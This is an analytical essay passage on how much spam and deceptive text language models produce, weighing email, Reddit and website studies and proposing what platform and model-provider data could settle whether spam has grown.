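The best estimate for text known to be unwanted comes from email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) studied emails that the security company Barracuda had identified as spam or attacks between February 2022 and April 2025. The study set its detectors' false positive rate using emails from before ChatGPT. By April 2025, models were writing about 51% of the spam. The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

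The first figure comes from a sample of spam that Barracuda's systems had caught, mostly from countries where English is widely spoken, though Columbia University's announcement applied it to spam in general (Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). If better wording helps spam get past filters, as Barracuda believes, models may have written more than 51% of all spam sent. The figure is also more than a year and a half old.

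### Most machine-written text is not spam

A detector can estimate how much text a model wrote, but not why someone posted it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of the papers added to a large biomedical archive at the end of 2025 were written with some help from a model. Few of those scientists were trying to deceive anyone about who they were. Pangram likewise found that people were more willing to use AI on professional sites, under their real names, than on casual and anonymous ones. Covert campaigns, by contrast, usually need accounts that conceal who runs them.

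Reddit's own figures also suggest that most machine-written posts come from people using a model for ordinary reasons. Reddit receives about 12 million posts and comments a day and says it catches 25,000 pieces of spam a day, some of it written by humans. If models wrote just 1% of all posts and comments, that would be 120,000 a day, almost five times the spam Reddit catches. Most of those would not be spam unless Reddit misses most of its spam. The 1% is only a rough guide, since nobody has measured the machine-written share of short comments.

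Machine-written websites seem to be more commercially motivated than other sites. According to He and Govindan, they more often sell goods and services and are less likely to invite readers to subscribe or return. Many share an owner. But a site that makes money from one-off visits may not be deceptive. Estimates of machine text also leave out deceptive material that people typed or copied, such as the stolen scholarship on the International Burke Institute's website.

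### More spam, or the same spam written differently

Even a perfect estimate of the machine-written share wouldn't show whether the total had grown. Suppose Barracuda caught 100 spam emails a day before ChatGPT. The 51% machine-written share in April 2025 could mean that it still caught 100 a day, with models replacing older methods for 51 of them. It could also mean that older methods still produced 100 a day and models added about 104, raising the total to about 204.

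The content of the emails suggests that models mainly replaced older methods. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than human-written ones, but were no more urgent in tone. Attackers also seemed to use models to word the same message in several ways, which spammers had long done with templates. Replacement also makes economic sense, since template text was already almost free and cheaper writing gave spammers little reason to send more.

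Growth in spam and propaganda is more likely where suitable text used to be expensive. Before language models, hardly anyone would have paid a person to write 420,000 individual sales pitches, as AkiraBot did, or a membership application for a server with seven users. DCWeekly more than doubled its output after adopting a model. These are individual operators, though, and others may have stopped posting at the same time, so these cases don't show that the total grew.

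Ibrahim and Zaki have the best before-and-after data for a forum. They compared 26 subreddits where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, with 90 about hobbies, such as r/knitting. By 2024 and 2025, the number of posts in the advice subreddits had risen 24% relative to the hobby ones. They scored 274,411 posts to see whether machine text explained the rise, but its share had grown by only two to three percentage points more in the advice subreddits than in the hobby ones. Changes in how Google showed Reddit's pages may explain more of the rise. They found no extra growth of machine text in the advice subreddits' comments, but their detectors could reliably recognise comments from only two of the four models they tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

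The study wasn't designed to measure spam. If spam had increased equally in both groups, the comparison between them would not have shown it. The researchers also left deleted and removed posts out of the text sample, so any spam that moderators had caught was missing.

Their results also show why comparing spam before and after ChatGPT could mislead. Posts in subreddits for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell 18% relative to the hobby subreddits after ChatGPT came out. The researchers repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates and found that those subreddits had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, so the drop may not mean that people were taking their questions to a chatbot. A doubling in spam counts after 2022 would also need to be checked against earlier trends.

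### What data would answer the question

A platform could measure the growth of spam by publishing the number of posts it removes as spam alongside the total number of posts, for the same periods and with the same definition of spam. Reddit publishes both kinds of figure, but its spam count also rises whenever its detection tools improve. It could separate better detection from more spam by running its current tools on a stored sample of posts from 2022, including those it removed at the time. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the removed posts.

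Removal counts also leave out spam that nobody noticed. To estimate how much there is, trained reviewers would have to examine a random sample of posts, along with private evidence such as login records. If 0.2% of posts were spam, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 spam posts, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.12% to 0.31%. At a minute per post and $15 an hour, the review would cost $2,500. A sample of that size is enough to detect a doubling of spam, but reliably detecting a 20% increase would take more than 200,000 posts from each period. Reviewing both samples would cost over $100,000, which a large platform could afford but most university researchers could not.

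Researchers would need access to such samples to check the platform's work. Ibrahim and Zaki got the text of Reddit posts and monthly counts from public archives, but not the login data that can link accounts to one operator. More access also reduces users' privacy. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect individual accounts' posting histories because their sample included forums for grieving people and survivors of abuse. A platform could let approved researchers run their analysis on its computers and take away only the totals.

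Model providers could help by sharing enough detail about each case for others to recognise the same operator, as OpenAI did using Anthropic's report. They could also publish how many suspicious accounts they investigated and how many of those investigations led to a public report. Neither step would reveal anything about operators who run open-weight models themselves, whose posts could appear only in samples from the platforms.
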